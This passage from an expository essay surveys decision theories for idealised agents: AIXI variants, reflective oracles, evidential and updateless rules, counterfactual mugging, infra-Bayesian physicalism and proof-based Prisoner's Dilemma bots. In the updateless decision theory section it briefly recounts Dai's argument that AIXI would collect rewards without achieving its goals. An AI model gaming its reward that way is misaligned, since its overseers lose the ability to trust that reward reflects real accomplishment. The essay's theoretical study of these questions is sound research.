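This is above one half for every value of c, so every reflective oracle must answer "defect". Both agents defect and earn 1 each. Either would still prefer to send a cooperating program for the organisers to copy, so the charge of reflective inconsistency applies even though each agent has a perfect model of the other.

The same happens in Newcomb's problem. A predictor with the oracle can now forecast the agent's choice, and the agent can model her doing so. But the agent still takes both boxes if it holds her forecast fixed while comparing its actions.

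A reflective AIXI that has to learn the game may do better, because its hypothesis class still contains the simple program in which the other player makes the same move as the agent. Agents that use Thompson sampling tend to rule out that program, because each copy draws its hypotheses separately and their moves sometimes differ. If these agents care almost entirely about the present round, the convergence theorem then implies that they will defect nearly every time.

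Demski and Garrabrant treat this as an open question about what an agent should count as part of itself. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, each might regard its decision as controlling both robots or only itself.

Reflective oracles are compatible with either view. In *Forum Digest*, Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicata, 2015) describes an early attempt to use the same oracles to build an updateless agent, which follows the policy that looked best before it received its observations. That agent acts as if its decision also determines what its exact copies do, so it would compare 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperate. Taylor considered the attempt unsatisfactory because it covers only exact copies, so an opponent whose code differed slightly would count as a separate player.

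## What changes when the agent predicts its own actions?

An agent that predicts its own actions can treat each one as evidence about the world. It can then take one box in Newcomb's problem, or cooperate with its copy, without believing that its choice causes the money to appear or the copy to cooperate. Researchers have designed several variants of AIXI that predict their own actions. All of them would still sometimes prefer to be a different agent, and self-prediction can give them a new reason to prefer it.

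AIXI's programs take actions as inputs and print percepts. In the fullest form of self-prediction, the programs take no inputs and print both, so each one describes a whole universe with the agent inside it. Let λ be such a program, h the history so far, a the next action, and ρ the weighted mixture of all the programs. When the agent considers taking a, it changes the weights:

$$w(\lambda\mid h,a)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)}$$

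Programs that made a likely gain weight, and programs that made it unlikely lose weight. AIXI has no such step.

Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes and gives these weights to four kinds of universe:

| The agent takes | Opaque box | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One box | Full | 0.45 |
| One box | Empty | 0.05 |
| Both | Full | 0.05 |
| Both | Empty | 0.45 |

In all four rows, the predictor finishes before the agent chooses, and the box's contents don't change afterwards. If the agent supposes that it takes one box, only the first two rows remain, so the box is full with probability 0.9 and one-boxing has an expected value of $900,000. Taking both boxes has an expected value of $101,000 by the same method. AIXI could take one box only because of programs in which its choice determines the contents.

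This is evidential decision theory (EDT), applied one action at a time. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* says such agents act as if their actions determined which universe they live in.

### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans its whole future from scratch in every cycle. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues defined an agent called Self-AIXI in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023) to replace most of this planning with learning. They modeled it on MuZero, a game-playing program that trains a network to predict the moves its own search will choose.

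Self-AIXI has two separate sets of beliefs. One is a mixture ξ of environments, as in AIXI, and the other is a mixture ζ of policies that the agent might be following. Percepts update ξ and actions update ζ. The agent then chooses

$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where Q is the expected reward for taking action a now and afterwards acting as ζ predicts. The only maximum is over the present action.

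At first, ζ may predict that the agent will act poorly, so Self-AIXI chooses the best action given that its later actions will be poor. This action is a small improvement, and it becomes part of the history from which ζ learns. As ζ learns to predict such improvements, the agent chooses the best action given that it will keep making them, which improves its behavior again. In the experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than a comparable approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

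Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's under two main assumptions. The first is that the class of policies contains Self-AIXI's own policy. They didn't construct such a class, but later work did, using reflective oracles. The second, "sensible off-policy", concerns the gap between the reward the agent could get from some point on and the reward it would get by acting as ζ predicts. The expected gap after the worst possible next action can exceed the gap after the actions the agent usually takes by at most a constant factor less than 1/γ, where γ is the discount per step. If γ is 0.99, the first gap can be only about 1% larger than the second.

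Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that this essentially assumes the conclusion, and gives an example called Sink or Swim. An agent on an island wants to reach a better one. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. AIXI jumps, because it assumes it will choose the best action once in the water. Self-AIXI uses ζ to predict its own action. If ζ gives swimming a probability of 0.4, jumping is worth only 0.4, so the agent stays and never finds out that it would have swum. The assumption fails because the gap is about 20% larger after jumping (0.6) than after staying (0.5).

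*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves Catt and colleagues' conjecture that the assumption holds except for some exotic classes of environments. For any fixed number of planning steps, it constructs a universal machine and a computable environment in which the agent never learns to act optimally by its own beliefs. The hypothesis class contains all programs, as usual, but the machine is rigged in the same way as the machines that make AIXI dogmatic. It is still unknown how often the assumption fails on an ordinary machine.

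Because the two sets of beliefs are separate, Self-AIXI's actions are evidence only about Self-AIXI. If it makes a generous move, it becomes more confident that it follows a generous policy, but it learns nothing about its copy. Where it converges to AIXI's performance, it has the same difficulties with predictors as AIXI. It has another difficulty in Sink or Swim, because if it could choose a program to act in its place, it would choose one that jumps and then swims. By its own standard of expected reward, it would rather be AIXI, even though nobody in the story reads its code.

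### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to make actions count as evidence is to apply Solomonoff's predictor to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It uses this single universal distribution to predict each percept, conditioning on the history and the action it is considering. It then plans as AIXI does, maximizing over every later action, so it would jump into the water.

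Wyeth and Hutter test this agent's predictions in perhaps the simplest environment that responds to actions. The agent outputs 0 or 1, and the environment returns the same number as the reward. A person would see the pattern within a few cycles.

If the environment always repeats the agent's action, AIXI is certain to learn this. Suppose the program "return the action" is 20 bits long. Then the probability that AIXI's mixture gives to all the percepts so far, given the actions, never falls below $2^{-20}$, so its predictions must approach certainty. But Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the corresponding probability under joint AIXI's distribution converges to 0. On that sequence, the agent never becomes permanently confident that the environment will repeat its action.

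Unlike AIXI's programs, joint AIXI's must also predict the actions. AIXI's copying program loses no weight when an action is surprising, but a joint program that treats each action as a coin flip loses half its weight with each one, so competing programs can gain relative weight. The harmful sequence has to be incomputable, because if a computable policy chose the actions, the policy and the environment together would be one of the agent's hypotheses, and its predictions would converge with probability 1. Joint AIXI's own policy is incomputable, so this guarantee doesn't cover it.

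The repair is to rescale the probabilities of the possible next symbols so that they add up to 1. Solomonoff's normalization divides each by their total:

$$\hat\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\frac{\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{x'}\xi(x'\mid x_{<t})}$$

Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this change, the agent learns to predict every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. They doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but nobody has settled the question.

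The repair's success shows that, without it, the agent's problem on the harmful sequence is missing probability rather than a persistent expectation of the wrong reward. The missing probability belongs to programs that reproduce the history up to the latest action and then stop. If missing probability represents death, as Martin, Everitt and Hutter proposed, the agent repeatedly suspects that it is about to die, even though the game only repeats its moves.

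This may never happen in practice, because the theorem concerns the worst possible actions and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would choose them. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that the technical difficulties justify Hutter's original decision to treat actions as inputs. They also mention an alternative that extracts an environment from each joint program and updates the weights only on percepts, so actions no longer count as evidence. Its predictions are never worse than AIXI's or joint AIXI's by more than a constant factor.

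Joint AIXI could reason about Newcomb's problem as in the table above and take one box, in which case it would have no reason to replace itself with a one-boxing agent. It is uncertain whether it would learn weights like those in the table, for the same reason that its other predictions are uncertain.

### An agent that has to trust itself

Reflective oracles remove the mismatch between joint AIXI and its hypotheses. Wyeth gives a joint predictor ξ and all of its programs access to the same oracle, so that the agent's own policy is among the things ξ can learn to predict. The agent chooses

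$$a_t\in\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma_i r_i\;\Big|\;h,a\Big]$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the weight on the reward at time i. As in Self-AIXI, only the present action is maximised, and ξ predicts the later ones. But the agent now has a single set of beliefs, so its actions can be evidence about anything.

Predicting later actions helps when something might interfere with them. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its processor and makes it misbehave. Suppose cleaning such a room properly is worth 1, skipping it is worth 0.3, and the robot behaves properly there only 20% of the time. AIXI would keep going back, because each time it plans to behave properly. A robot that predicts its own actions values the room at 0.2 and skips it. Unlike Wyeth's earlier modification of AIXI, this design doesn't have to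 recalculate what the agent would have chosen in each past cycle. The design does less well if the interference always swaps two actions, because the agent selects the action it wants to end up with and gets the other one.

The price is the problem in Sink or Swim. Wyeth tried to remove it by assuming self-trust. Write ψ for the true environment and $\psi^{\pi_S}$ for the universe in which the agent acts in ψ by its own rule from now on. Self-trust means that

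$$\xi\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\psi^{\pi_S}$$

Self-trust here means that the agent puts at least 1 − δ of its belief on the hypothesis that it will keep choosing as it does now. Wyeth's post claimed to prove that, in a deterministic environment, an agent with enough self-trust acts almost as well as one that plans its whole future. Wyeth has since added a note saying that the proof is broken and the theorem is probably false as stated, because the agent can undervalue actions that its policy doesn't take.

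Sink or Swim shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent's own rule has it stay, and the agent is 99% sure that it will follow the rule. It gives the other 1% to a hypothesis in which it is erratic, jumps half the time, and nearly always sinks. When the agent considers jumping, it has to condition on an action that the 99% hypothesis rules out, which leaves only the erratic hypothesis. The agent expects to drown if it jumps, so it stays, just as the 99% hypothesis predicted. The same thing happens if the agent is 99.9999% sure that it will follow its rule.

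The agent would need to trust itself even after an action it doesn't expect to take. If it had an exact model of its own policy for every possible history, choosing the best action at each step would produce an optimal plan. Ordinary experience doesn't provide such a model, because the agent never sees what it does after the actions it avoids. Until it has one, it would still prefer to hand control to a program that it could rely on to swim.

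### Agents that expect others to be like them

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by a team at Google that includes Hutter, applies the same idea to groups of agents. Its agents also choose evidentially and hold joint beliefs about their actions and percepts, but in most of its results they can plan many steps ahead. The paper mainly studies what such agents end up doing when they interact.

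The test for a Nash equilibrium is to change one player's strategy alone, which is odd to imagine if both players run the same code. In a "subjective embedded equilibrium", each agent does what is best given its beliefs, including beliefs about what its actions indicate about others, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. An "embedded equilibrium" also requires the agents to agree on what an unplayed action would indicate. This agreement comes from a common distribution over the universes consistent with known facts, such as that both players run the same program.

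Mutual cooperation in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma can be an embedded equilibrium, although it is never a Nash equilibrium. Since both players always cooperate, they can't learn from experience what a defection would indicate about the other player's action. To settle this, we assign mutual defection a tiny probability ε and let ε shrink to zero. However small ε is, a player that supposes it defects must conclude that the other defects too. If ε were instead assigned to one player defecting alone, a defection would indicate that the other player still cooperates, and cooperating would no longer be the best reply. The equilibrium concept therefore permits cooperation between copies, but the fact that they are copies has to be specified separately.

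The paper also shows how the agents could learn this fact. In its example, mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. The agents play repeatedly but care only about the present round. Each starts with a probability α that the other is an identical copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from a prior over policies. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy drawn in this way defects in each of the first k rounds against a player who also defects. After k rounds of mutual defection, cooperating is better when

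$$\alpha>\frac{m_k}{1+m_k}$$

This is the point at which the agent thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy. Before the first round, $m_0$ is 1, so α must exceed one half. Suppose α is 0.1, 5% of the prior is on policies that always defect in such a game, and the combined weight of the other policies that have defected so far halves each round. The threshold is about 0.144 after three rounds and about 0.099 after four, which is below α, so the agents defect four times and cooperate from then on. If 20% of the prior were on constant defection, the threshold would never fall below 0.167, and they would defect forever. An agent in that position would still prefer to send a cooperating program for the organisers to copy, just as AIXI would.

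Self-prediction isn't necessary for this result. The paper shows that an agent with beliefs only about its environment cooperates under the same threshold if it gives weight α to an environment that returns the agent's own move. The same environment program lets AIXItl cooperate with its copy. Self-prediction becomes an advantage when the agent knows more about the world, because AIXI's detailed models need extra instructions to make the two moves match, whereas a universe program generates both by running the same code twice.

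The paper argues that simplicity also favours a large α, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the weights of all the possible different opponents add up. If an agent takes 1,000 bits, a universe with one particular different opponent takes about 1,000 more bits to describe, but there are roughly $2^{1000}$ possible opponents of that length. α depends on how much simpler "copy the first agent" is than "pick another agent", and both instructions are short.

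A related theorem is more secure. For a policy π and an environment ν that together form a universe λ, the paper measures their similarity by roughly the number of bits saved by describing them together:

$$S\approx K(\pi)+K(\nu)-K(\lambda)$$

where K is the length of the shortest description. If the policy takes 1,000 bits, an environment that contains a copy of it takes 1,200, and the two together take 1,250, the saving is 950 bits. On every universal machine, some policies and environments have as large a saving as one likes. A simplicity prior therefore never treats the agent and its surroundings as independent.

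An agent that predicts its actions and percepts jointly doesn't necessarily make very different predictions from one that uses separate mixtures for them, as Self-AIXI does. Wyeth shows that the two agree up to a constant factor when everything has access to the same reflective oracle. The separate mixtures can include an environment that responds to each action as the joint agent would predict after learning that it had taken that action. The constant factor matters little over a long life, but it may decide the outcome of a single game against a copy of the agent.

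The paper uses reflective oracles and a new device, the "reflective universal inductor", to give its agents a grain of truth. This device answers questions only about the predictions of one universal mixture, and the programs in that mixture may consult the same device. Unlike a reflective oracle, it doesn't assign outputs to programs that run forever. However, all agents must share one prior, and each may ask only a limited number of questions per action, which makes exact planning over an infinite future impossible. Agents that plan further ahead and more accurately as time passes still approach an approximate equilibrium.

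With suitable hypotheses, agents that repeatedly play a known game and see each other's moves converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. If they all have the same beliefs, they also converge to an approximate embedded equilibrium. The guarantee is much weaker in more general environments, where agents see different things and have to learn what rewards their actions bring. Any deterministic policies form a subjective embedded equilibrium under some set of beliefs.

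All of these agents are incomputable and need a common oracle, which the paper describes as a kind of "precomputed consistency". How an agent could safely modify its own decision rule remains an open problem in this framework.

### Objections to treating actions as evidence

The usual objection to EDT is the smoking lesion problem, where an agent gives up a harmless pleasure because indulging would be evidence of something bad. A standard answer, the tickle defence, is that indulging stops being evidence once the agent understands its own motives. If the lesion works by producing an urge, and the agent already knows whether it has the urge, its decision gives no further evidence about the lesion. A self-predicting agent might seem well placed to use this defence, because it can learn how its decisions arise.

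But the defence can fail when the agent is certain of its own choice. Suppose that the agent has the lesion with probability 0.5, that the lesion always causes cancer, and that cancer is worth −10 and smoking is worth 1. The agent is 99% sure that its calculation determines its action and that the lesion plays no part. It gives the other 1% to a hypothesis in which people with the lesion smoke 90% of the time and people without it smoke 10% of the time. If the calculation comes out against smoking, the agent could smoke only under the 1% hypothesis. Conditional on smoking, the probability of the lesion is therefore 0.9, so smoking is worth 1 − 9 = −8. Abstaining leaves the probability near 0.5 and is worth about −5. The agent abstains, gains nothing by it, and treats its abstinence as confirming that its calculation determines its action.

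This is the same trap as in Sink or Swim, and a little randomness removes it. If 5% of the time the agent does the opposite of what it calculates, then smoking is mostly a sign of a random slip. The probability of the lesion is then about 0.54 if the agent smokes and 0.50 if it abstains, and the pleasure of smoking outweighs this difference. Wyeth similarly assumes that every action has some fixed chance of occurring, to ensure that the agent's estimates for all of its actions become accurate.

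But the same randomness destroys cooperation between copies. If two copies each intend to cooperate but slip independently 5% of the time, a copy that defects has slipped at random, and the other has probably cooperated. With the payoffs above, defecting is worth 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 = 2.9, and cooperating is worth 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. An agent that learns from these slips will come to prefer defection. The equilibrium in which copies cooperate avoids this only through the assumption that if one copy defected, which never happens in that equilibrium, the other would too.

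Without randomness, the agent's decisions depend on what it believes about actions it is almost sure not to take. Wyeth asks what would happen if the agent read its own source code and became nearly certain of its next decision. The calculation would still be defined, because the predictor gives every finite history a probability above zero, but nobody has worked out whether the answers would be sensible. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adds that evidential reasoning can make dogmatic beliefs worse. AIXI is deterred from disobeying only if it believes that disobedience brings punishment, while an evidential agent can be deterred just by believing that disobedient agents tend to live in bad universes.

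The paper defends EDT by arguing that causal decision theory treats an action as an intervention from outside the world, which is artificial for an agent that is part of it. An agent that ignores what its action indicates therefore discards information about similar agents. This argument is good for the game against a copy, where the connection comes from the decision procedure itself, but less persuasive for the lesion case, where the connection has nothing to do with how the agent decides.

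Even an evidential agent with ideal beliefs would sometimes want to be a different kind of agent. In the Parfit's hitchhiker problem, it would keep the money once in town, so the driver would leave it in the desert. If it won the coin toss for a dollar worth $3 to its copy, it would keep the dollar, even if it were sure that the copy would have handed the dollar over after winning. Before the rescue or the toss, each of the four agents would choose a more generous program to act in its place if it understood the situation.

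These cases call for an agent that evaluates whole policies, including what it would have done after observations it never made. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* leaves this approach aside because it is hard to formalise for an agent that acts and learns step by step.

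## Which decision rules were proposed to avoid the problem?

Most of the proposed rules change what an agent varies when it compares its options. AIXI varies its action and leaves everything earlier unchanged. Under these rules, an agent instead supposes that its whole calculation gives a different answer, wherever that calculation is running, or that it had a different policy from the start. Yudkowsky and Wei Dai, who had both already criticised AIXI, developed the best-known rules, though AIXI was only one of several things that prompted their work.

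### From the Golden Law to timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky proposed the Golden Law in 2003. Under this rule, an agent chooses for every sufficiently similar decision process. The rule is based on the claim that mathematically similar processes make correlated decisions. It covers a copy of the agent in another room and, because it includes processes that ran in the past, a predictor who once simulated the agent.

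An agent that follows the law cooperates with an exact copy and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The law came up in the argument about AIXI, but Yudkowsky derived it from a formula by Dai, which weights each state of the world by its probability if the agent chose the action. The law didn't specify what counts as sufficiently similar.

Timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky outlined in 2009, replaces the appeal to similarity with a diagram of causes. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* condenses it into one instruction, which is to choose as though controlling the output of the abstract computation that one implements. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* gives the formula:

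$$\arg\max_a\sum_o U(o)\,P(\text{this computation yields }a\;\square\!\!\rightarrow o)$$

The formula for timeless decision theory (TDT) differs from the one for causal decision theory (CDT) only in what the agent hypothetically changes. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's source code influences both its action and the prediction. When a CDT agent considers taking both boxes, it cuts the link between its code and its action, so the probability that the opaque box is full stays the same. A TDT agent adds a node to the diagram for the output of its calculation, with arrows to its action and the prediction. Changing that output affects both, so the agent takes one box.

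Evidential decision theory (EDT) also recommends taking one box, but it disagrees with TDT about the smoking lesion. TDT's causal graph has no arrow from the output of the calculation to the lesion, so changing the output doesn't affect the lesion, and the TDT agent smokes.

Under timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent that knows it faces a copy can infer that the copy's moves will match its own because both machines run the same calculation, whereas AIXI has to learn this from experience.

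The published motive for TDT was not AIXI. LessWrong's *Timeless Decision Theory* attributes the theory to the view that rationality should be about achieving one's ends, which CDT agents fail to do in some cases. The same entry lists functional decision theory (FDT) as its replacement. Yudkowsky and Soares stated that rule in 2017. For an agent with beliefs P, a diagram G and an observation x, it is

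$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\arg\max_a\mathbb{E}\,[\,U\mid do(\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=a)\,]$$

where "do" means setting a point in the diagram to a value and following the arrows forward. The decision procedure appears on both sides because the agent is asking which output of this very procedure would be best. The observation x also has an unusual role. A CDT agent that observes x revises its probabilities. An FDT agent keeps its original probabilities and uses x only to identify which output it is choosing, namely the one for input x. This second change comes from Dai's line of work.

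### Updateless decision theory

Dai first objected to AIXI's rewards. In April 2002 Hutter invited a mailing list to discuss the theory, and Dai (2002) argued in *Re: decision theory papers* that AIXI's real goals are in the environment, which has to judge the agent's behaviour and reward it accordingly. Unless the part that judges is as intelligent as the agent, the agent will find ways to collect rewards without achieving anything. Dai wanted goals about the environment's internal state, because people care about things they will never see, such as what happens after they die.

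The rule that Dai posted in August 2009 under the title *Towards a New Decision Theory* has goals of this kind. The agent is an algorithm S. It cares about a list of programs P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, which might be the universe, and it has a utility function U over the ways those programs could run. When S receives an input X, it considers each possible output Y and estimates how all the programs would run if S returned Y on that input. Then it returns the Y that maximises

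$$\sum_{E}P_Y(E)\,U(E)$$

where E is a complete list of execution histories, one for each program. A program is affected if it calls S, or if it contains a different algorithm that must give the same output.

In the game against a copy, the universe program calls S twice with the same input, so if S returns "cooperate", both players cooperate. In Newcomb's problem, the program calls S once to make the prediction and once to choose which boxes to open. The agent takes one box because doing so gives the highest payoff, without having to decide whether its choice causes the prediction.

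The algorithm, which became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), never updates its beliefs. Unlike AIXI, it keeps the programs that contradict its input X, though it can ignore any program that its output on X doesn't affect.

An agent that never updates can still learn, which Dai illustrates with an urn of five red and five white balls. The agent predicts the colour of each ball as it is drawn and is scored on accuracy. The best rule assigns red a probability of 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball, as if the agent had updated. The prediction after one red ball affects the score only when the first ball is red, so the agent can choose it by considering only those cases.

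Dai revised the rule in 2010, because choosing one output at a time can fail when copies need to act differently. Suppose two copies receive the numbers 1 and 2, and both win if one says A and the other says B. If each works out its own output separately, nothing ensures that they differ. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the revised version. Before looking at its input, the agent calculates for every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs

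$$EU(f)=\sum_{E}M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

where M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent implements f. It finds the best mapping and then looks up its input. Here one best mapping says A for 1 and B for 2, and both copies find it if they break ties in the same way.

Dai's motives for UDT included a problem with AIXI, but not its behaviour with copies or predictors. The 2009 post doesn't mention AIXI. Dai's 2012 post *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* gives ten problems, one of which is how to build something like AIXI that cares about the external world instead of its inputs. Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma are separate items. In a comment on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai later recalled that the original reason for going updateless was anthropic reasoning, which concerns what people should infer from their own existence when there may be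 several copies of them.

### Counterfactual mugging

Counterfactual mugging is the case that best separates these rules. Vladimir Nesov introduced it on 19 March 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. In Dai's version, if the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000 only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega asks for the money.

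Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Even with a poor predictor, paying is the better policy if it raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point. But after heads, paying costs $100 and gains nothing. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that CDT and EDT agents both refuse then, although they would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss.

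AIXI also refuses to pay, unless it expects a later reward for paying. Once it has seen heads, it rules out every program in which the coin landed tails, and those are the only programs in which it could receive the $10,000. Giving more weight to programs that copy its moves wouldn't help, for the same reason as in the coin-toss game between copies. If AIXI could install another program before the toss, it would install one that pays.

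| Rule | What the agent varies | Game against a copy | Newcomb's problem | Counterfactual mugging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDT | Its physical action | Defects | Takes both | Refuses |
| EDT | Its evidence about the world | Cooperates | Takes one | Refuses |
| TDT | The output of its calculation, after updating | Cooperates | Takes one | Refuses |
| FDT | The output for the present input, without updating | Cooperates | Takes one | Pays |
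| UDT | The same, or the whole policy in the revised version | Cooperates | Takes one | Pays |

TDT is therefore also reflectively inconsistent, the fault it was meant to remove. A TDT agent that expected a counterfactual mugging would rewrite itself to be updateless, just as a CDT agent that expected Newcomb's problem would rewrite itself. Yudkowsky accepted in 2009 that, because of this argument, everyone might have to adopt Dai's rule, but he said its treatment of anthropic questions was very hard to accept.

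The revised UDT passes the test almost by construction, because any program the agent might install is a policy, and the agent has already compared all policies by the same standard. The agent can still prefer to be replaced in a game that penalizes its method of calculation, such as the one where Omega defects against hot computers. One objection in the 2009 discussion was that UDT is nearly vacuous, since it is consistent by definition and doesn't specify how to find a good policy.

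### Kosoy's measure of intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician working on AI alignment, tried to keep AIXI's universal prior and replace its decision rule. Kosoy started from Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which assumes Cartesian separation between agent and environment. Kosoy's *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* instead makes the agent part of a universe, as Orseau and Ring had done, and treats the agent's program Q as a decision that somebody made at time t. Different ways of valuing that decision give different measures of intelligence.

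On the evidential measure, the score of a program Q is the expected utility of the universe given that Q appears at time t. A program can therefore score well merely because it is more common in good universes. On the causal measure, a "divine intervention" puts Q in place at time t regardless of what happened before. The best program on this measure takes both boxes whenever the predictor filled them before t. The successor that a CDT agent builds for itself has the same arbitrary cutoff.

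*Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* (2014) was Kosoy's first attempt to build an updateless measure in full. It assumed a model of the agent's hardware, and it assumed that the universe had obeyed this model up to some time. If the agent later found even a small violation from that period, it lost all grounds for trusting its own mind. For instance, a program that believed it was a human brain obeying quantum physics might discover that it was a simulation accurate only to the level of molecules.

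Kosoy's second version uses two universes. In the ideal one, X, the agent's hardware always works as designed. The physical one, Y, can contain anvils. The intelligence of program q is

$$I(q)=\mathbb{E}_{T\mid N}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\,\mathbb{E}_{L}\,[\,U(Y_D)\mid Q(X_T)=q\,]$$

T is a random program that obeys the hardware design N and produces the ideal universe, and Q reads the agent's code from that universe. D is a random program that produces the physical universe, weighted by the universal prior without updating. The two universes are connected only by logic. If the process that writes the agent's code in the ideal universe gives q, then similar processes in the physical universe probably do too. The score of q is therefore the value that UDT would place on the decision to create it.

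The logical expectation, L, estimates a digit of the utility by comparing the chance that a random string of bits proves "if the code is q, the digit is 1" with the chance that it proves "if the code is q, the digit is 0". All the rules in this family have a difficulty when the code is provably not q. Both statements then have proofs, because anything follows from a false assumption, and the estimate depends on which proofs are shorter.

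### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy next developed infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel. It is the worst-case theory behind Aryal and colleagues' agent, and each of its hypotheses is a set of probability distributions. Kosoy told the podcast AXRP (2022) that this idea comes from imprecise probability theory.

An earlier AXRP (2021) episode presents the theory as also suited to environments that can simulate the agent. In Newcomb's problem, the hypothesis has two members. In one, the predictor expected one-boxing and filled the box. In the other, she expected two-boxing and left it empty. A technical device then assigns infinite reward to any action that contradicts the prediction:

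| Action | She expected one-boxing | She expected two-boxing | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that prepares for the worst never counts on the infinite rewards, so in effect it considers only correct predictions and takes one box.

The device can fail when both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor fills the large box only if the agent would take it alone when it sees that the box is full. An agent with that policy may still consider the case where she predicted otherwise. It would then see an empty box and could not contradict her prediction, so its worst case is $1,000 whichever policy it has. If she sometimes fills the box by mistake, the agent can contradict a wrong prediction, and it one-boxes. A later post, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*,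 covers the opaque, transparent and noisy versions as well as counterfactual mugging, and proves that the theory comes close to the best decision under a certain condition.

Physicalism, the second part of the proposal, is meant to remove the Cartesian separation. Kosoy and Appel describe problems with this separation in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021). The laws of physics don't single out any observer, so a hypothesis for AIXI needs "bridge rules" that locate its camera in the universe and translate physical states into pixels. These rules may be longer than the laws themselves. AIXI also assigns too much probability to some strange hypotheses. "Every pixel goes black" is simple to describe in terms of its percepts, so a program in which everything changes after that event is only slightly longer than one in which nothing does. AIXI should therefore be quite unsure what happens after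 someone throws a towel over its camera, even though a change in the laws of physics triggered by a towel would be extremely complicated to state.

A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about physical states and the outputs of programs. An operation called the bridge transform is used to infer from this belief which programs the universe is running. It is based on the idea that if the universe runs a program, the result must leave a physical trace. Suppose a lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if a program returns 0, and with probability 0.2 if it returns 1. The two distributions overlap by 0.3, so the probability that the universe is not running the program is at most 0.3. If the lamp behaved identically in both cases, there would be no evidence that the program was running. The agent must be uncertain about what programs return, because if it were certain that 2 + 2 = 4, it would find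 that fact recorded everywhere.

The agent locates itself by finding where its own source code runs. To evaluate a policy, it supposes that this code follows the policy on every history that really occurs. A UDT agent also considers what its policy would make copies with false memories do. Kosoy and Appel reject this because an agent that can't trust its memory can't learn. Two copies with the same real history still choose the same action, so the agent cooperates with its copy.

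There is no obvious "physicalist AIXI", since an uncomputable agent has no source code to look for. Kosoy and Appel expect to prove that computable agents can score arbitrarily high on a physicalist measure of intelligence, with no single best agent.

The proposal's main drawback is its "monotonicity principle", which doesn't match human preferences. The bridge transform can show that a program is running but never that it isn't, so an agent's losses must never increase when more programs run. For a selfish agent, death is then the worst possible outcome, and extra copies never make things worse. In the main construction, only the best-off copy counts. Such an agent would hand over the dollar in the coin-toss game because the other copy gets $3, but it would also accept any amount of suffering in one copy for a small gain to a better-off one.

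Kosoy reviewed *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* a year later and called this the strongest objection. Kosoy said that every known solution required accepting something philosophically strange, but still considered the theory the best guess. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents a version meant to work without the principle.

### Programs that read each other's code

All these rules need a way to establish that two calculations will agree. If the players can read each other's source code, they can try to prove it. The simplest program of this sort cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. Nobody can exploit it, but it defects against a copy of itself written in another programming language. Simulating the opponent doesn't work either, as Matching Pennies showed.

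In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014), LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues use proofs instead. Their first program, FairBot, searches for a proof in ordinary arithmetic that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, each one's move depends on what can be proved about the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent.

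A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 can be used to decide between them. Let □φ mean "there is a proof of φ". By Löb's theorem, a formal system that proves □φ → φ also proves φ. Let A mean that the first FairBot cooperates and B that the second does.

1. If A has a proof, the second FairBot finds it and cooperates, so □A → B.
2. For the same reason, □B → A.
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each, so □(A and B) → (A and B).
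4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B".

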